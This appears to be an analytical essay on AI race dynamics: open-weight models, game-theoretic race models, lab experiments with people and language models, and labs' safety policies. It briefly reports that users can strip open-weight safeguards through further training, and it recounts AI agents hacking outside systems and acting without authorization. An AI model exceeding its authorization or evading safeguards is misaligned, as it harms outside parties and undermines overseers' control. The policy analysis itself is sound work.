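A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can keep the model's safeguards in place. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organizations can use Mythos. This arrangement works because Anthropic controls who can use each version.

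Nobody has that kind of control over an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can leave out the filters that check questions and answers, and can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* calls the safeguards of such models easy to bypass for this reason. In a controlled test by Epoch, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input.

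Ordinary businesses have good reasons to choose these models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found the Chinese ones to be about four months behind the American frontier and drastically cheaper to use. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per test task at $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, $0.32 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Users can also modify the models for their own needs, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions.

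Ease of customization matters most to the selection argument because it moves the decision about safety from a handful of developers to thousands of users, few of whom will keep a safeguard that gets in their way. What they remove depends on what they want. A company that uses an open model as its purchasing agent may well strip out the refusals and skip the monitoring, but it has no reason to remove the training that makes the agent follow instructions, since an agent that ignores them is useless. Users will probably keep an alignment method that is part of what makes a model useful. If a method costs extra, such as having an employee approve every action, each user will keep it only as long as they are willing to pay for it.

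Christiano's demand for competitive methods is therefore most persuasive for open-weight models. A closed developer can absorb a 5% alignment tax and impose the result on all its customers, but the publisher of an open model can only offer a safe default that users can change. Regulation has also concentrated on closed developers so far. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

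### How many rivals, and how close?

Two developers may be enough for a race, because each can fear that the other will get ahead. There were at least two in late 2026 by any count, so the premise of several capable developers holds in this minimal sense. It would fail only if one company's private lead were much longer than its public one, and the estimated two-month gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is far too short for that.

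Followers can displace a leading developer only if they lag by less time than its alignment method adds. On the public evidence, no developer leads by enough to stay ahead while using the method from the first section, which adds nine months to development. If Anthropic alone adopted it, OpenAI would be ahead immediately. If both adopted it, Google and Moonshot would probably reach today's best public scores before the nine months were over. A method that added one month would still put Anthropic behind OpenAI if OpenAI skipped it, but if both used it, no other developer would be close enough to overtake them. How much safety work the leaders can do without being overtaken therefore depends less on the number of developers than on whether the top two act together.

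A developer can also lose first place without losing the market. A buyer that doesn't need the best model may prefer one that trails it by a few months and costs much less. A careful developer that fell three months behind could presumably find customers by charging less. It would be in more trouble if its alignment method slowed every generation of models, because the gap would then keep growing. How long it could last would depend as much on the speed of AI progress as on its rivals.

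The weakest-link argument still holds if the lag is much longer. If a certain level of capability is enough for a catastrophe, it makes little difference whether the last of the ten developers reaches it three months after the first or twelve. Once one of them publishes its weights, people outside those ten developers could also build an unsafe system. A longer lag does give the leaders time to prepare defenses before less careful developers catch up.

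## When do rivals race even though racing endangers them all?

If only one of OpenAI and Anthropic used a slow alignment method, it would fall behind the other. According to step 3 of the selection argument, at least one developer will skip such a method unless something enforceable prevents it. But an unsafe system could also ruin the company that builds it, and a company that expects this has a selfish reason to be careful.

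Economists study such situations with models in which each player does what is best for itself, given what the others do. If no player could gain by changing its choice alone, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. Racing can be an equilibrium even when every player would be better off if they all slowed down. Restraint can also be an equilibrium, in which case it needs no enforcement.

### Cutting corners to finish first

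*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

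A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. (If µ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.) More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger µ makes it safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. A competitive alignment method would help in the same way, since skipping it would hardly improve a team's chance of winning.

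Knowledge makes things worse. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. More teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. When µ, which measures how much skill matters, is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

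In all of these equilibria the most capable team wins. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is also at least as safe as any other team. The danger arises because fear of losing makes even the most capable team take fewer precautions. The model therefore supports the version of the selection argument in which careful developers give up their methods, rather than the one in which careless developers displace them.

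### Two firms that can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed, and sets a threshold for how capable AI can be without danger. If the more capable firm passes that threshold, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means staying at the threshold as it rises.

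Each firm's profits grow as its own capability grows, at a rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a rate β. In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster beyond the threshold is constant, and whether the firms race depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves at half that speed. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety research then adds 10 percentage points to its own yearly profit growth and takes 5 from its rival's.

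| Yearly risk of disaster | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, despite the risk |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both would rather pace together, but slowing down against a rival that keeps racing doesn't pay |
| Above 10% | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

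Below 5%, neither firm wants an agreement, so a voluntary one would be useless. The public might badly want one, since a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe is terrible for them, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms count only their own lost profits. This is the externality from step 4. The firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm to others.

Between 5% and 10%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader whose rival races earns only about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough to make it race. If each firm expected the other to slow down, neither would want to race. An agreement without penalties could therefore work in this range by changing what the firms expect.

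Pacing also has to start early enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait for it. Waiting can be worthwhile if the leader is only slightly beyond the safety threshold. A leader far beyond it keeps racing, because a pause would mean a long period of lost growth while existing systems remained dangerous.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it moved at 80% of full speed in the example above, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Firms would then be willing to pace at lower levels of danger, because they would give up less growth by doing so. This is a reason to value an alignment method that slows firms less, even if it is still not fully competitive.

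### What firms can hide

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress for a while. A new model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm can use this delay to race in secret. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead that the rival can't remove by racing too. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a delay of 52 days (the previous section's rough estimate for Anthropic) would allow a secret lead of 26 days' full-speed progress.

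Hidden progress matters most at intermediate levels of risk, where fear of starting a race is what makes firms hold back. Pacing can last there only if the delay before rivals discover hidden progress is short enough. In the running example, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, the longest tolerable delay is about one year when the yearly risk is 5.5%, and about six years when it is 7.5%. A few months of secrecy would then matter only if the risk were barely above the lower cutoff. But if profits, discounting and risk all moved ten times as fast, which is conceivable for AI, the limits would shrink to about five weeks and seven and a half months.

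Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay before each firm sees what its rivals are doing. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so firms may still race because they see each other racing.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model cannot respond to what rivals do, so knowing more only helps them decide when to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up, which discourages rivals from doing so. In practice, a test showing that a competitor is close behind might frighten the leader into cutting corners or reassure it that nobody has broken an agreement.

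### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers takeoff, defined as the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that finishes takeoff earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

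Takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months when a common rule holds every lab to the same research share, set to maximize their combined payoff.

The 18 months are an assumption, and the 69 months are what the model implies if the labs coordinate, so neither figure is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so.

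The labs race for two reasons. First, finishing a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, but only by reducing its rivals' odds, so the labs as a group gain nothing from it. Second, a lab that speeds up endangers all three labs but considers only its own potential loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

These effects determine how much safety a lab demands before it will accept a delay. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers this hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 points of the difference and the contest for 7.5.

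Gan also removed each effect separately. The 37 months in the table follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
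| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each effect makes the other worse, so removing either one slows the labs greatly. The contest therefore explains 91% of the extra danger from racing if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes it second, for an average of 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, so the commercial prize is not always the main problem.

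The common rule in the table is also extreme, since it almost stops capability research. If the rule is limited to a 12-month delay in takeoff, it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%.

One lab acting alone achieves much less. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of the improvement from the common rule. The other two labs still compete with each other, and a catastrophe at either one ruins the careful lab as well.

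Part of this pessimism comes from the model's design. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole of takeoff, so a lab cannot offer to stay slow only as long as its rivals do. Firms can make that offer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader that slows down may bring about lasting restraint by both firms. Gan's result therefore applies best to an unconditional promise to stay slow.

Faster racing also undoes part of the benefit of requiring more safety work. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. When safety research becomes more productive, labs also race faster, which undoes roughly a quarter to a third of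 the benefit. Better alignment methods are still worth having in this model, but they don't remove the reason to race.

Gan finds that open source can slow every lab down. If every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities, they all work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each lab's research also brings forward everyone's arrival and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the lab weighs the whole danger against its own gain. The labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

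Real open source is very different from Gan's model. Developers publish late and keep some research private, which gives them a lead again, and their discoveries also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Publishing an AI model's weights also lets users remove its safeguards, as the previous section described. Gan's result shows that speed is attractive in large part because of the lead it brings, but not that releasing today's models would make AI development safer.

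### Do more rivals make a race more dangerous?

In Gan's main scenario, labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about recklessness. In this model, players choose how loosely to restrain a technology. Looser restraint improves a player's chance of winning a prize, but past an unknown limit it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The least restrained player alone determines whether the limit is crossed. If the prize is worth half as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology, Polborn's formula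 gives a 9% chance of catastrophe with two players, 7% with five and 4% with ten.

In both models, a small increase in speed or strength improves a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. The contests therefore don't explain the disagreement.

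The models differ mainly in how they treat danger. Gan keeps the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share and divides it among the labs, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the danger as more labs join. In Polborn's model, a player that becomes the least restrained bears the full consequences of triggering a catastrophe, however many others die with it.

Gan also tried giving each lab a fixed amount of hazard. The pressure from the contest then peaks at three labs and falls when there are more. It peaks at three rather than two because Gan's prize is worth three times what a surviving lab has without it. Polborn's result requires a prize worth no more than what a survivor has without it, and Polborn's formula also peaks at three players when the prize is as large as Gan's.

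In the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, more labs still meant more total danger, because each lab adds its own chance of failure, like the ten developers in the weakest-link example. In Polborn's model, ten players are no more dangerous than one with the same restraint, because they all face the same unknown limit. Real developers probably fall between the two models. They use similar methods, so a hidden flaw might affect all of them, but they also run separate projects that can fail independently.

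The number of rivals may matter less than who they are. In Polborn's model, all players end up with the same level of restraint, and the player that values winning most determines how strict that level can be. If one player is looser than the rest, the others have no reason to hold back, because the danger depends only on the loosest player and their own caution lowers their chance of winning. If a small advantage is decisive enough, everyone abandons restraint completely, even for a prize that is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

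### Races in the laboratory

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested how people behave in an online game that 340 participants completed in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

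Unsafe choices created a risk that a winner would lose all earnings from the race. A player who always chose unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

| Maximum private risk | Average rate of unsafe choices from round 2 | Average points if both always play safe | Average points if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
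| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

The last two columns follow from the game's rules and its expected length of nine rounds. At 10%, two players did slightly better by racing than by staying safe. At 60% and 90%, they did far worse by racing, yet people still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

One explanation is that a tiny lead won the whole prize. If both players otherwise stayed safe for nine rounds, a single unsafe choice turned a tie into a win, and even in the 90% version that choice carried only a 10% risk of losing everything. Real AI markets rarely work this way, since a company that comes a close second can still sell its products.

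The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% versions and found no difference between them. They added the 10% version later. Its higher rate of unsafe choices is weak evidence that people respond to danger, because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

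Participants responded more clearly to each other. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so in the previous round. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's picture, in which restraint depends on what the other side does. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Both findings need repeating because they came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

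The experiment also left out the shared disaster. An unsafe player risked only its own winnings. A setback took nothing from its opponent, and could even spare the opponent from envying a richer rival. The results therefore apply more to competition between people who gamble with their own money than to competition between companies that could destroy one another.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. It compared 420 records of individual play by the models with 340 by people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

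The models also responded differently to higher risk. Gemini-3-Flash chose unsafe development 100% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 72% when it was 60%, and 54% when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano's rate stayed between 12% and 15%. Each of these rates comes from only 20 players. Claude Opus 5 raced almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Pham and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano made them 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. These results don't settle the disagreement between Gan and Polborn, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

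It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, also raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI systems make such decisions, the wording of their instructions could matter more than the incentives.

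### What restraint needs without enforcement

In all the formal models, developers hold back only if they have enough to lose themselves, so danger to the public has no effect unless they share in it or care about it. They also act on the danger they believe in, which may be far from the real one. In the running example, a firm that puts the yearly risk at 3% wants to race, while one that puts it at 12% wants to slow down. If the two are rivals, Polborn's model suggests that the more confident firm will determine how fast both go. Evidence that convinces the most confident developer of the danger could therefore achieve more than an agreement among developers who are already worried.

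Visibility between firms matters most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming, because each firm is then willing to hold back as long as the other does and needs to know quickly if the other stops. With enough danger and enough visibility, self-interested developers can keep using an alignment method that slows them down, even if no government makes them, so step 3 does not always hold. But the same conditions often allow a race too, so developers need some reason to expect restraint from each other before they begin.

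## Have AI companies kept costly safety commitments while rivals pressed ahead?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish rules about what they must do before they train or release a dangerous model. The rules cover misuse and theft as well as alignment. No government wrote them, so they offer a test of step 3 of the selection argument. If companies can hold back without enforcement, they should keep these rules even when a rival is close behind and doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

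### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to PC Gamer, the original policy said Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

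Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and it had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But until it changed the policy, the duty to pause applied whatever its rivals did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that duty. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

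Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

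Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation the selection argument is about. The first promise resembles Hubinger's training competitiveness, since Anthropic would give up its lead for safety, but no more than that. Anthropic would struggle to show that it has a lead, because OpenAI is level with it on public tests. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but this leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

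Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. The first was that dangerous capabilities had turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The second was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that a single company might find it impossible to put the strictest safeguards in place. RAND, for example, describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

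The policy also makes the selection argument, which it presents as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition".

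But Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected a pause to lose it customers or its position, before any pause had done so.

### What a rival's release can change

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause within a day.

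Google applies a similar idea in its ordinary risk assessments. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the factors to consider before a release include the capabilities and safeguards that other public models already have. Google writes that if similar models have few safeguards, the risk its own model adds "is likely low". It also writes that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

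| Company | If a close rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weak safeguards | Limits on this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No promise to delay | If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish its reasoning, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve |
| OpenAI | May lower its requirements | Must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
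| Google | May count the added risk of misuse as low | Must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |

Developers choosing safeguards have good reason to consider rivals' models when the risk is misuse. If a free model already explains how to carry out a cyberattack, refusing to explain it protects few people, because the attacker can use the free model. Rivals' models matter much less when the risk is an AI system pursuing goals of its own, because other unsafe systems don't make a developer's own system any less dangerous. In the earlier example of ten developers with unsafe systems, making one system safe still lowers the chance of a catastrophe within ten years, though only slightly, from 63% to about 60%.

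Google's rules partly reflect this difference. Google considers other companies' models when it assesses misuse, but doesn't mention them in its criteria for deploying models that could automate AI research or escape oversight. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's policy makes this distinction.

These rules could reinforce one another. If one developer drops a safeguard, OpenAI may lower its standard to slightly above that developer's, and Google may then judge that its own release adds little risk. But the rules haven't obviously had that effect so far. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment. When GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards rather than a lower standard. OpenAI was still referring readers to the April 2025 framework at that point, on 1 September 2026, but had begun to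 rewrite it.

Safety rules can also spread between companies. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later copied its filters against biological weapons. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few had done so, those companies usually became more interested in the practice. If Amodei is right, a safety measure can offset part of the competitive disadvantage it creates by attracting staff, which would weaken step 4.

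### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't sure its models were dangerous enough to need them. It later described the costs as reasonable.

OpenAI accepted a larger measurable burden in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. If this applied to everything OpenAI runs, and its computing power doubled every nine months, as new capacity does worldwide, OpenAI would need about ten weeks of growth to make up the difference. That is a noticeable alignment tax when the two leaders are level, but a company can survive it if the overhead doesn't rise with every new model.

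Anthropic and OpenAI have also paused some training. Anthropic paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted without authorization. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. A pause in training sets a company back more than a late release, because a company that delays a release can still use the finished model for its own research.

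Outside evaluators have gained more access too. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. This access requires the companies to give up some secrecy and makes it harder for them to race in secret, but it doesn't slow development by itself.

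There is also evidence of the opposite behavior. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a late-September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On the day of the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, so the delay didn't mean going without new money.

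### The calls for pacing in autumn 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic declined to call for an immediate pause by one company, arguing that this would change who led the field without giving the world time to deliberate. Quartz (2026) reported that, for a slowdown to be credible, Anthropic said several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought this would be difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

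Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the least demanding of the three. The other two needed governments, so Anthropic couldn't have taken them alone.

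The American government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
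2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outsider checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. A company can pass every check while developing at full speed, so the Accord leaves the incentive to race in place. It may still help companies trust each other if the outside checks are honest and their results become known. According to Basu, Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

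The Accord covers no Chinese developer, and an agreement that includes one seems distant. Within days of the signing, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The US and Chinese governments had at least set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow development at the frontier. Under that speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

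Anthropic also announced two measures of its own. It paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security work caught up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use that model for research to make future AI more capable. The waiting period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

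Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased model was very good, so the rise doesn't show that they reward caution.

The 14-day wait also delays research very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would double their speed, waiting two weeks for it sets them back one week. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the wait plainly inadequate and discussed a scenario in which six more generations of Claude lead to a far more powerful system. Six such waits total 12 weeks, and the actual delay would be shorter because work continues during them.

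### Pressure, a change of mind or a cheap promise?

A company that weakens a safety promise may be responding to competition. It may also have decided that the danger is smaller than it thought, or the promise may never have required it to give anything up.

Anthropic seems to have dropped its promise because it changed its view of what a company can achieve by stopping alone. It was clearly still worried, since its recommendations for the industry as a whole remained demanding and Amodei asked everyone to slow down seven months later. The February revision is weaker evidence for the selection argument than it first appears, because Anthropic acted on its belief that a lone pause would fail and would have done the same if that belief were wrong.

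One of OpenAI's revisions more plausibly reflects a changed view of the danger. In April 2025, the company moved large-scale persuasion by AI out of its framework after deciding to focus on harms that are severe and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI didn't cite rivals as a reason, but the change reduced the testing it was required to do, so competition could have played a part.

There is also a good case that the old promises demanded little. Anthropic's had never forced it to stop for long, because it could meet the third level of safeguards and had left the higher levels largely undefined. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, Anthropic made that level easier to meet by no longer requiring security that could stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on theft by employees. That may be true, but a company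 looking for an easier standard could make the same argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI's framework as not much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work.

The best evidence of competitive pressure is that Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while the one it might want for everybody is 60 to 90. Amodei announced both figures in the same essay, so a change of mind about the danger can't explain the difference. The comparison isn't exact, since the longer wait would apply only to much stronger models and Anthropic describes its own as a first small step. But the difference is what you would expect from a company that wants to be careful and is afraid of falling behind.

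The training pauses, by contrast, suggest that companies will sometimes slow down for safety. Two companies in a very close race each paused some valuable work, though no law required it. But they did so after alarming incidents, and because both paused, neither case clearly shows a company holding back while its closest rival pressed ahead.

A more decisive test would come if one of the two leading companies paused for several months while the other visibly continued. If the company resumed only after finishing its safety work, despite losing its lead, that would be strong evidence against step 3. If it resumed as soon as its rival caught up, with the safety work unfinished, that would support the selection argument much better than a promise withdrawn in advance.

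## Do safety methods make AI systems less useful?

Step 1 of the selection argument requires safety methods to have a cost, and OpenAI's new monitoring does. But other methods improve a system enough to earn more than they cost.

Whether a safety method makes an AI system more useful to the company that buys it depends largely on who benefits. A company notices if its purchasing agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, and it will pay for an agent that doesn't do this. Other methods only prevent rare disasters or protect outsiders. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a company that gives it 50,000 tasks a year would see a disaster about once in 20 years, so it can hardly tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. A developer with 10,000 such customers would hear of about 500 disasters a year if the customers reported them all.

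### Methods that buyers want

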